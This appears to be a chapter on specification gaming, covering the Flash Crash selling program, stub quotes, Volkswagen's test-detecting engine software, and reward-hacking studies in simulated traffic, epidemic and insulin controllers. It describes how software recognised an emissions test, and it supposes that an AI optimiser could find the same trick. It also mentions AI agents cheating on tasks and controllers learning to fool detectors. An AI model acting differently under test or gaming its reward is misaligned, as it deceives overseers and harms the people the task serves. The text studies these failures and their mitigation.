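| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 percent, to its low of 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes, with prices rising fast |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

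Just before the pause, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left in the market, under 1 percent of the morning's level.

The pause came from Stop Logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Many traders place stop orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a chosen level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 percent at that day's low. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. An auction then set a new starting price.

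According to the joint report, the pause relieved some of the selling pressure and brought buyers back. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that as the market fell, a public data feed reported trades in a large S&P 500 fund with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the feed began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and add that the pause may have been needed before the feed could recover.

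Individual shares were hit hardest after the futures fell. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and a significant number of firms left the market. Some sell orders then met only "stub quotes", offers to buy at absurd prices such as one cent. Accenture's shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

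The stub quotes are also an example of specification gaming. Market makers, firms that undertake to offer prices to both buyers and sellers, had to quote prices continuously. A bid of one cent met this requirement even when the firm had no wish to trade. The rule was presumably meant to ensure that sellers could find a real buyer. But exchanges posted some of these quotes on the firms' behalf, so they must have known that the rule had become a formality.

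### The dispute over the cause

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the joint report's emphasis on Waddell & Reed. It called the order a legitimate hedge and noted that the program made less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The program sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

The joint report's figures support the second point. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so. It therefore sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, so rapid selling alone did not make prices fall when there were enough buyers. The program based its target on the previous minute's volume, which helps explain the 5 percent figure. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 percent of the old volume is 4.5 percent of the new. CME Group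 also defended the order as one that adapted to market liquidity, but this assumes that volume measured liquidity.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The combined holdings of all the short-term traders acting as intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings fit the joint report's explanation but don't independently confirm it, because the report drew on an early version of the same study.

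Bart Yueshen and Albert Menkveld studied how arbitrage links markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy where the price is low and sell where it is higher, which connects a seller in one market with buyers in others. Menkveld explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017) that prices in different markets moved unusually far apart seconds before the crash. This suggests that arbitrage had weakened, leaving the large seller with only the buyers in its own market. On this account, the same order might have done much less harm if arbitrage had been working normally.

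Eric Scott Hunsader, founder of the data firm Nanex, disputed that the program watched only volume, telling The Trade that it "definitely takes price into consideration". Nanex argued that Waddell & Reed never sent orders that would execute immediately at whatever price was available. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had Waddell & Reed's own trading data, found that half its orders were of this type and half set a minimum price. *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*, in Financial Planning, reported that Nanex also said Waddell & Reed's trades did not occur near the point where the crash began.

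In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", placing large orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply and demand. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year, but this doesn't establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich considered the spoofing allegations entirely correct (UC Santa Cruz, 2016), but thought the crash could have happened without Sarao. He and his colleagues found many sell orders waiting in the hour before the crash, but at prices far from the current one, and such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, though they couldn't rule out that some trading programs reacted to them.

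The instruction was poor whichever of these accounts is right. If spoofing, weak arbitrage or late data started the fall, the program still sold faster as the panic raised the volume. If Hunsader is right, the program considered price when it placed individual orders, but volume still determined how much it tried to sell. aiCIO also mentions a price below which the program would not sell. If there was one, it was too low to matter, because the program kept selling until it had finished. The evidence doesn't show that the instruction caused the crash by itself, and the program's selling during the recovery is a good reason to doubt that it did.

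The damage was also limited because the program, unlike the robot in the theorem on omitted features, had a fixed amount to sell and stopped at 75,000 contracts.

### Limits outside the programs

A seller can put a price limit into the program, which Alison Crosthwait of the broker Instinet called an important layer of protection. But a limit weakens a hedge. If the program had stopped selling after a fall of 2 percent, Waddell & Reed would have had much less protection in the situation it feared.

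An exchange can instead apply one limit to all traders. Stop Logic is a protection layer that works this way, and Waddell & Reed could not have raised its threshold the way somebody raised the probes at Taum Sauk. In May 2010 the SEC announced similar "circuit breakers" that would pause trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved too far.

In 2013 a system called limit up-limit down replaced them. It blocks trades too far above or below a share's average price over the last few minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close.

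The crash also showed why such limits have to apply across markets. The five-second pause covered all E-mini trading, so buyers and sellers stopped at the same time. When individual firms shut down their own systems, buyers withdrew but sell orders kept arriving. CME Group asked regulators for uniform price limits in shares and futures, and for an end to stub quotes.

None of these limits corrects a seller's instruction. After the pause on 6 May, Waddell & Reed's program went back to following volume and did less harm only because buyers had returned.

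### The four questions

The program carried out its instruction, and Waddell & Reed got its hedge. But the firm had tied its selling to a share of trading volume to avoid pushing the price down, and according to the abstract of Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, *The Flash Crash*, such a crash can be extremely costly for the large seller. People wrote the program's rule and chose its settings, so the program did not have to discover the behaviour. With the stub quotes, by contrast, people chose to satisfy the wording of a rule that someone else had written.

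| Case | Objective met? | Result wanted? | What found the behaviour | Learned controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling program | Yes, 75,000 contracts sold at a rate tied to volume | No | The designers' own rule, with the seller's settings | No |
| Stub quotes | Yes, a price was always on display | Presumably not, though exchanges tolerated it | Choice, by people who knew the rule | No |

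## Engine software written to pass the test: Volkswagen's diesels

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the limit on exhaust emissions in the laboratory but emitted many times that limit on the road. Like the market makers with their one-cent quotes, Volkswagen satisfied the wording of a rule that somebody else had written, but unlike them, it hid what it was doing.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of each pollutant a new car may emit. For the cars in this case, the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to health, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. To check compliance, a laboratory puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a device that holds the car in place while its wheels turn, and a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. The main American sequence, FTP-75, imitates an 11.04-mile city trip with frequent stops and lasts 1,877 seconds.

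Emissions during those 31 minutes are a proxy for emissions on the road. Regulators publish the sequence so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer gets the same treatment. But this also means manufacturers know in advance how fast the car will be going at every second of the test.

### What the engine's computer has to trade off

A computer called the engine control unit runs a modern diesel engine. It repeatedly reads sensors for speed, temperature, air pressure and the position of the accelerator pedal, calculates what the engine should do, and adjusts the fuel injectors and air valves. It is a controller, like the computer at the invented dam, but it has to balance several aims at once.

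Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, describe three ways to reduce NOx, each with its own cost:

| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Sends some exhaust back into the engine | More soot |
| NOx trap | Stores NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, then clears it by running the engine on extra fuel for 2 to 10 seconds | More fuel and more soot |
| Urea injection | Adds a urea fluid to the exhaust | A more complex system, and a tank to refill |

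The soot collects in a particulate filter, which has to burn it off about every 500 kilometres and wears down each time. According to a New York State lawsuit cited by Contag and colleagues, Volkswagen's filter lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the rules required 120,000. Reducing NOx all the time would therefore have worsened fuel economy, worn out filters faster, or both. Volkswagen avoided most of this by reducing NOx only during the test, which the car still passed.

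### How the software recognised a test

Contag and colleagues worked out the method from the engine software. They collected 926 versions of it, some from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and others from enthusiasts who modify their cars. They also collected technical documents that carry the copyright of Bosch, which makes the control unit. They could not be certain that all the documents were genuine, but the key parts matched the code.

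The code that detected a test had a harmless-sounding name, the "customer-specific acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software checked a few temperatures and the air pressure against ranges so wide that almost any start would pass. It then put the engine in test mode and looked for signs that no test was taking place.

The most important check compared time with distance. Let $d(s)$ be the distance the car has covered $s$ seconds after it first exceeds a set speed. For each known test $i$, the software stored a lower limit $L_i(s)$ and an upper limit $U_i(s)$ on that distance. Unless one of a few simpler checks ended it earlier, test mode lasted until time $t$ if, for at least one test $i$,

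$$L_i(s)\le d(s)\le U_i(s)\quad\text{for every } s\le t$$

Later versions had up to seven pairs of limits. Once the car had gone outside every pair, the engine switched to its normal settings, which changed the fuel injection and often the amount of exhaust it recirculated.

The software treated every drive as a test until it could rule one out, because leaving test mode in the laboratory would make the car fail, while staying in it on the road would only waste a little fuel.

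In December 2014, some new versions of the Passat's engine software also began to check the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has no reason to turn on a dynamometer. These versions compared driving with more official tests than any other version, so an ordinary trip was more likely to resemble a test by accident. California's regulators were already investigating Volkswagen.

Contag and colleagues found a potential device of this kind in 406 of the 926 versions. They found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. Bosch apparently wrote it, and Volkswagen switched it on by setting its numerical values.

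Other manufacturers used simpler methods. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This stopped them from stalling but exceeded the carbon monoxide limit, and the official test was run with the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues found a timer in the Fiat 500X's software. For the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, the software could clear the NOx trap on a special schedule, and afterwards it cleared the trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, but a timer doesn't need one because it relies only on tests being short.

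### Three cars on the road

A small study produced the evidence that exposed Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary traffic. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the measurements, taken with portable equipment on motorways, in cities and on a mountain road in California. The university later confirmed that the two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens, and Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) identifies them as a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat.

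| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 50% below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 64% below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another maker's car with urea injection | Not measured in this study | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The team had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. They also started each drive with a warm engine, which normally emits less NOx than a cold one. The other maker's car showed that a diesel could meet the limit in normal traffic, although not on a steep road.

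Thompson and colleagues suggested innocent explanations for the second Volkswagen, such as a catalyst that was too small or a setting that saved urea so that owners could refill it less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued a notice of violation alleging that Volkswagen's 2.0-litre diesels emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed. The company had already admitted installing the software in nearly half a million American cars, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service. A second notice in November covered 3.0-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the standard. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 cars in the United States.

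In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over the smaller engines, and in December it agreed to recall 83,000 cars with the larger engine. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The repairs took longer. California rejected Volkswagen's first plan for the 2.0-litre cars in January 2016, and regulators were still approving modifications in July 2018. The delay suggests that keeping the engines permanently in test mode was not an acceptable repair, perhaps because it would wear the filters.

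### One program, two authors

Whether this was specification gaming depends on whose objective we mean. The software did what Volkswagen wanted by passing the test and avoiding the cost of clean exhaust the rest of the time. This worked for the company until somebody measured the cars' emissions on the road. The EPA wanted clean air, but the cars were clean only for half an hour in a laboratory, so Volkswagen had used the software to game the regulator's objective.

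The EPA's rules set an emissions limit and also banned "defeat devices", which they defined as anything that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. There were exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen met the numerical limit as measured in the laboratory, but it broke the law by violating this ban.

In the dam example's terms, the ban was a constraint. Regulators had foreseen this kind of gaming and forbidden it, but their standard test couldn't show whether a manufacturer had obeyed. Splinter's *Volkswagen isn't the first company to use software to break the law* reports that in 1998 Ford paid $7.8 million over software that let 60,000 vans pollute more on the highway to get better mileage. So the EPA had known for years that carmakers could hide such a strategy in software.

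### Could a program find the same trick by itself?

One could object that this was simply fraud. People knew what the law required, chose to break it and concealed what they had done. On this view, the software carried out a dishonest instruction, so the case is not evidence of what computers do when their instructions are honest.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier accepts the facts behind this objection but draws a different conclusion. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) writes that the Volkswagen story involves no AI, only engineers who programmed an ordinary computer to cheat. He then imagines asking an AI system to design engine software that performs as well as possible and still passes the emissions test. Schneier argues that a human engineer could not arrive at Volkswagen's solution without realising it was cheating, but an AI system, which has no concept of cheating,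 might choose it because it scores well. The programmers would see good performance and a passed test, and possibly nobody would ever find out why.

The solution would score well because it saves fuel outside tests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that keeping the exhaust clean uses 5 percent more fuel, and that a car spends one hour in every 1,000 in a test. Software that keeps the exhaust clean only during tests would then use 0.005 percent more fuel. It would pass, as would software that keeps the exhaust clean all the time. A program that searches for the lowest fuel use among designs that pass will therefore select the test-only software if it finds it, even if the program has no information about regulators.

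For this to happen, the software's inputs must differ between the test and the road. They do, since an engine control unit receives the car's speed and can also receive the angle of the steering wheel. The score must also depend on driving outside the test. If the designers score the software only on the official test cycle, recognising the test doesn't improve its score. The software may still pollute on the road, but only because its score doesn't penalise that. A carmaker would want to include road driving in the score because its customers care about fuel economy there.

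Schneier also describes a related real case. In 2018 a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he trained it with a reward for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back to detect collisions. Unlike Volkswagen's software, the robot did not have to tell a test from normal use.

Schneier's engine example remains a thought experiment. He infers what a program might do from examples involving vacuum cleaners and simulations, and does not report that anyone has given a learning program this task. His claim that AI has no concept of cheating also fits the systems of 2021 better than later language models, which can explain what Volkswagen did wrong. The AI agents that cheated on their tasks in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence than any example involving cars on whether that knowledge stops them from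 cheating.

Volkswagen's diesels are therefore no evidence that learned controllers recognise tests unprompted, as the objection says. But they show that software that recognises a test can work in a real machine and pass official tests for years. A program searching for high scores could find the same solution without anyone intending fraud.

Schneier notes that programmers can forbid this trick, now that they know about it, by telling the system not to behave differently during a test. He doubts that this solves the general problem, because there will be other tricks they haven't thought of. The American ban on defeat devices has a similar limitation, since a rule against behaving differently is only useful if somebody can detect the difference.

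### Tests that the manufacturer cannot predict

A week after the first notice, the EPA told carmakers it would add checks for defeat devices to its testing. The agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, agreed, saying in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

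ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, using data largely from members of a European Commission working group. The group was already drafting a road test, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017.

Moving a test onto the road helps because traffic and hills make each drive different, so the software has no fixed profile to compare the drive with. But each of the known tricks relied on a different regularity. The Cadillacs relied on the air conditioning being off, the Fiat's timer on the length of the test, and Volkswagen's software on the sequence of speeds and later on the steering wheel. The Fiat's timer would still have worked if only the speeds had varied. A regulator has to vary everything the car's sensors can register, or at least keep the manufacturer from knowing what will stay the same. In a white paper listed under ICCT's *VW defeat devices*, researchers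 set out a seven-step method that uses vehicle tests to look for suspicious changes in how an engine controls its emissions.

Unpredictable tests are less fair, however. In the West Virginia study, the Volkswagen with a NOx trap emitted 0.41 grams of NOx per kilometre on one motorway run and 0.81 on another along the same route. On the second run it met rush-hour traffic and was burning soot out of its filter. The difference didn't matter for a car so far above the limit, but a car close to the limit might pass or fail by luck. A regulator can allow for this by setting a looser limit for road tests, but manufacturers can then build cars that emit up to that limit.

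Inspectors can also read the software. Contag and colleagues built a program that searches engine code for pairs of time and distance limits. It works at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test, but it was not designed to find timers like the one in the Fiat. A learned controller would be even harder to inspect, because it might recognise a test without storing any table of limits that an inspector could find.

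### Does a defeat device need a purpose?

A court in London has since had to decide what the European ban on defeat devices means. The case combined about 1.6 million claims against many of the world's carmakers, and the trial in late 2025 examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and the Peugeot-Citroën group. The court gave its judgment on 10 July 2026.

*Dieselgate England* (Mondaq, 2026) explains that the judge rejected the claimants' argument that a car's emissions should hardly differ between the test and the road. She held that claimants must prove an improper purpose, namely to make the car behave differently when it detects the test. On that reading, she found no defeat device in the Ford, Renault and Nissan cars. She did find one in various Mercedes cars, involving a coolant temperature sensor, and one in various Peugeot-Citroën cars, involving the way the engine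 injects fuel. Because appeals are likely, she also recorded what she would have found on a broader reading. A separate trial on compensation is due in October 2026.

The claimants' reading relies on comparing measurements, so it would cover Schneier's imagined engine whether a person or a program designed it. The judge's reading depends on a purpose, and a carmaker whose program found the trick unprompted could say that nobody had that purpose. The court did not have to decide such a case, because people had designed all the software in front of it.

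### The four questions

Volkswagen's engine software needs two rows because the answers depend on who wrote the specification. Only the regulator's row is specification gaming, with the qualification that the company also broke an explicit ban. People who knew the test deliberately designed a way to recognise it, and the controller in the car only followed the rules they had written.

| Case | Objective met? | Result wanted? | What found the behaviour | Learned controller? |
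|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, by the regulator's objective | Yes in the laboratory test, but in breach of the ban on defeat devices | No | Choice, by people who knew the test | No |
| Volkswagen, by the company's own objective | Yes, until road tests exposed it | Yes | The designers' own rule | No |

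## Learned controllers in simulation: traffic, epidemics and insulin

Volkswagen employees knew of a weakness in the emissions test and wrote software to exploit it. A learned controller can find such a weakness during training without anyone looking for it. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulations, where a controller can make millions of mistakes without hurting anybody.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which also produced the boat that circled in a lagoon. One example is a program that gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Every five minutes it receives the patient's glucose readings and insulin doses from the past four hours and chooses the next dose. A formula then turns the outcome into a reward. The program's policy, or rule for choosing doses, is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable parameters. The doses are roughly random at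 first, but the training algorithm keeps adjusting the parameters so that doses that led to more reward become more likely. The training includes no explanation of diabetes, so the program learns only what increases its reward.

### Nine proxies and three kinds of error

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the first systematic study of how such controllers game their rewards, a behavior known in AI research as reward hacking. They trained each controller on a proxy reward, then judged it by a "true" reward, which represents what the designer wants and which the controller never received in training. If the proxy reward goes up while the true reward goes down, the controller is gaming the proxy.

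They used four simulators:

- **Traffic.** Self-driving cars share a road with simulated human drivers, and the controller sets the self-driving cars' acceleration.
- **Epidemic.** Each day the controller raises, lowers or keeps the level of COVID-19 restrictions in a city modelled on Austin, Texas. It receives test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Insulin.** The controller treats the simulated patient described above.
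- **Riverraid.** In this Atari game, a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

Each of their nine proxies contains one of three errors. A proxy has the wrong weights if it covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a designer may want short commutes and gentle acceleration, but penalise hard acceleration too lightly. A proxy uses the wrong concept if it measures something other than the goal, such as average speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

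The same errors occur without learning. The penalty at the invented dam had the wrong weight, λ = 0.1. The operators at Three Mile Island used the wrong concept when they treated the level in one tank as a measure of the water in the reactor. The dam's original objective had the wrong scope because it covered the lake but not the river.

| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
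|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
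| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with few shots instead of points | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The last two columns record what happened as Pan and colleagues trained larger networks.

### The car that never merges

In the clearest case, self-driving cars on a slip road have to join a motorway full of human drivers. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones kept the self-driving cars stopped on the slip road, so motorway traffic moved faster but the passengers in the stopped cars never completed their commutes.

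Some invented numbers show why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second and one car wants to join. If it merges, it drives at 25 m/s and the others slow to 28. If it stops, the others stay at 30. The average speeds are

$$\frac{20\times 28+25}{21}\approx 27.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20\times 30+0}{21}\approx 28.6$$

Stopping scores higher than merging because 20 drivers each gain 2 m/s, a total of 40, while the stopped car loses only 25. With 12 cars on the motorway, the total gain would be 24, so merging would score higher.

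If the goal is to reduce total commute time instead, merging is better. Over three kilometres, the 20 drivers save about 7 seconds each if the car doesn't merge, or 143 seconds altogether, but a passenger who waits ten minutes on the slip road loses 600 seconds. A stopped car lowers average speed by the same amount however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing.

### Lockdowns and insulin

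In the epidemic simulator, the proxy covered public health and the economy but left out the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than small ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they scored very well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because people may not accept strict rules while hospitals still have few patients.

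The insulin proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward was the cost to a patient who pays for both insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

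### More capable controllers, and sudden drops

Pan and colleagues varied the networks' capability by changing their number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew.

The researchers also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one simulator. In Riverraid they trained the controller for longer, using the proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell. Larger networks had caused no harm with this proxy, so a designer who varied only network size would have missed the problem. In traffic they let the controller set acceleration in finer steps, which left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator they gave the controller better information by testing more people, and the true reward again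 fell slightly while the proxy reward changed little.

Besides using a larger network, developers can search harder for a high score by having a language model design policies. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that one such method did substantially better in the traffic and insulin simulators than reinforcement learning with the same number of trials.

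In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. This matters because engineers often test a small version first and assume that a larger one will behave similarly. The small traffic controller merges, and its proxy and true rewards both look fine, so testing it gives no warning. Stopping on the slip road is a different strategy from merging slowly, so engineers can't predict it by extending a trend. Stopping presumably always earned a higher proxy reward, but the small networks hadn't learned to do it.

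A safer procedure is to test every new version at full strength and to measure the true goal at least occasionally. That may be expensive, and in an epidemic or on a road network the true goal can be hard to observe. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect gaming without measuring the true goal. They gave each detector a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best. The detector compared an unknown controller's actions with what the trusted policy would have done in the same situations.

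A detector's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen bad controller as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Three detectors scored between 45 and 89 percent across five tasks. The two that averaged the differences over time did best on a road that narrows from four lanes to one, but scored only 53 and 55 percent when the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. The third, which used the spread of the differences, scored 71 percent with that proxy and 88 percent on the epidemic, but only 57 percent when the proxy measured speed near the merge.

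Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and a designer who doesn't know which error the proxy contains can't tell which detector to use. The tests were also small, with 10 to 23 controllers per task. Pan and colleagues add that a controller may learn to fool a detector included in its training objective.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Controllers gamed these proxies even though most were strongly correlated with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A good proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that a trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a controller optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the trusted policy.

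When people drive, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road permanently, so their driving gives no evidence about how speed relates to commute time when a car does. Optimisation leads the controller into that situation because speed, the proxy, is high there, and the correlation no longer holds.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a controller for departing from the trusted policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy. Let $\tilde\Delta$ be the controller's gain in proxy reward over the trusted policy and $\Delta$ its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. They prove that

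$$\Delta\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

as long as the controller never does anything that the trusted policy would never do. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the two differ in how often they reach each situation and take each action there. It is zero if they behave identically, and it grows quickly when the controller seeks out rare situations.

With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and $\chi^2=1$, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. If the controller spends 10 percent of its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends 0.1 percent, $\chi^2$ is at least 9.8, and the proxy gain has to exceed about 1.9 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement.

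A simpler method, common in the training of language models, penalises differences between the controller's actions and those of the trusted policy. This can fail when small differences add up. A controller that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at every step looks nearly identical to it, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods on three of Pan's simulators. In their insulin task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy overemphasises saving money.

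| True reward (closer to zero is better) | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, actions kept close | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, situations kept close | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three simulations. Keeping the situations the controller encountered close to those the trusted policy encountered prevented this, and achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in traffic and insulin, but only 21 percent in the epidemic. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the same set-up, the trusted epidemic policy imitates strategies that governments used during the pandemic.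 The best strategy in the simulator may be very different, in which case a controller that has to stay close to those strategies can't reach it.

The table also makes the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because it reports each method's best result over several penalty strengths. Finding the best strength requires the true reward, which a designer may not have. The strength recommended in the theory depends on $r$, and estimating $r$ takes at least a sample of true rewards.

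### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for proxies that are safe however hard a program optimises them. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another that the true reward ranks higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three equally. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the robot can game it, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, cleaning fewer rooms never scores higher than cleaning more.

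This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic 60 percent of the time and does nothing else. Its proxy reward and its value to the owner both average 0.6. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, its average proxy reward falls to 0.5, but its average value to the owner rises to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the controller may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. If the controller must choose from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. Restricting what a controller can do may therefore be more realistic than looking for a perfect proxy.

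The theorem shows that a pair of wrongly ranked policies exists, but training may never find them, so a controller won't necessarily game its reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it counts harmless cases. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but the existence of such a policy would make the proxy hackable.

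### Penalising known tricks

A designer who already knows how a controller exploits its objective can penalise that behaviour directly. Osei (2026) tried this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a simple sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. A robot trained on the sensor's count covered two dirty squares and delivered nothing to the bin.

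Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying some at the end. The new robot reached the same sensor score, 23 out of a possible 24, but used no rugs and delivered two of the four units of dirt. But it also trained for longer, 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards the first robot's. The demonstrations may therefore have mattered as much as the penalty.

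Osei also proved a result about a hard constraint, but trained only with the penalty. In this world, dirt can disappear from the sensor's view only if the robot delivers it, covers it or is still carrying it. The gain in the sensor's score therefore equals units delivered plus violations. If the designer stops the robot after $K$ violations, the number of units in the bin must be at least the sensor's gain minus $K$. The second robot had a gain of 3 and delivered two units, so it committed one violation. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still carrying dirt, although Osei describes its policy as free of such behaviour.

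The proof requires a complete list of the ways to cheat, which is easy to write for a small grid that Osei designed and much harder to write for a road or a hospital.

### Were these rewards chosen to fail?

Researchers put the errors into the rewards in Pan's experiment on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary designers go wrong. A sceptic can also object that researchers tested these rewards in simplified worlds.

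Researchers also chose the "true" rewards, so those are open to question. Pan's larger insulin controllers made the patient healthier at a higher price, which many people would call good treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles and made health the true goal. The epidemic result is a failure only if political cost matters enough to outweigh the gains in health and freedom. The slip road result is better evidence, because nobody wants the cars there to wait forever.

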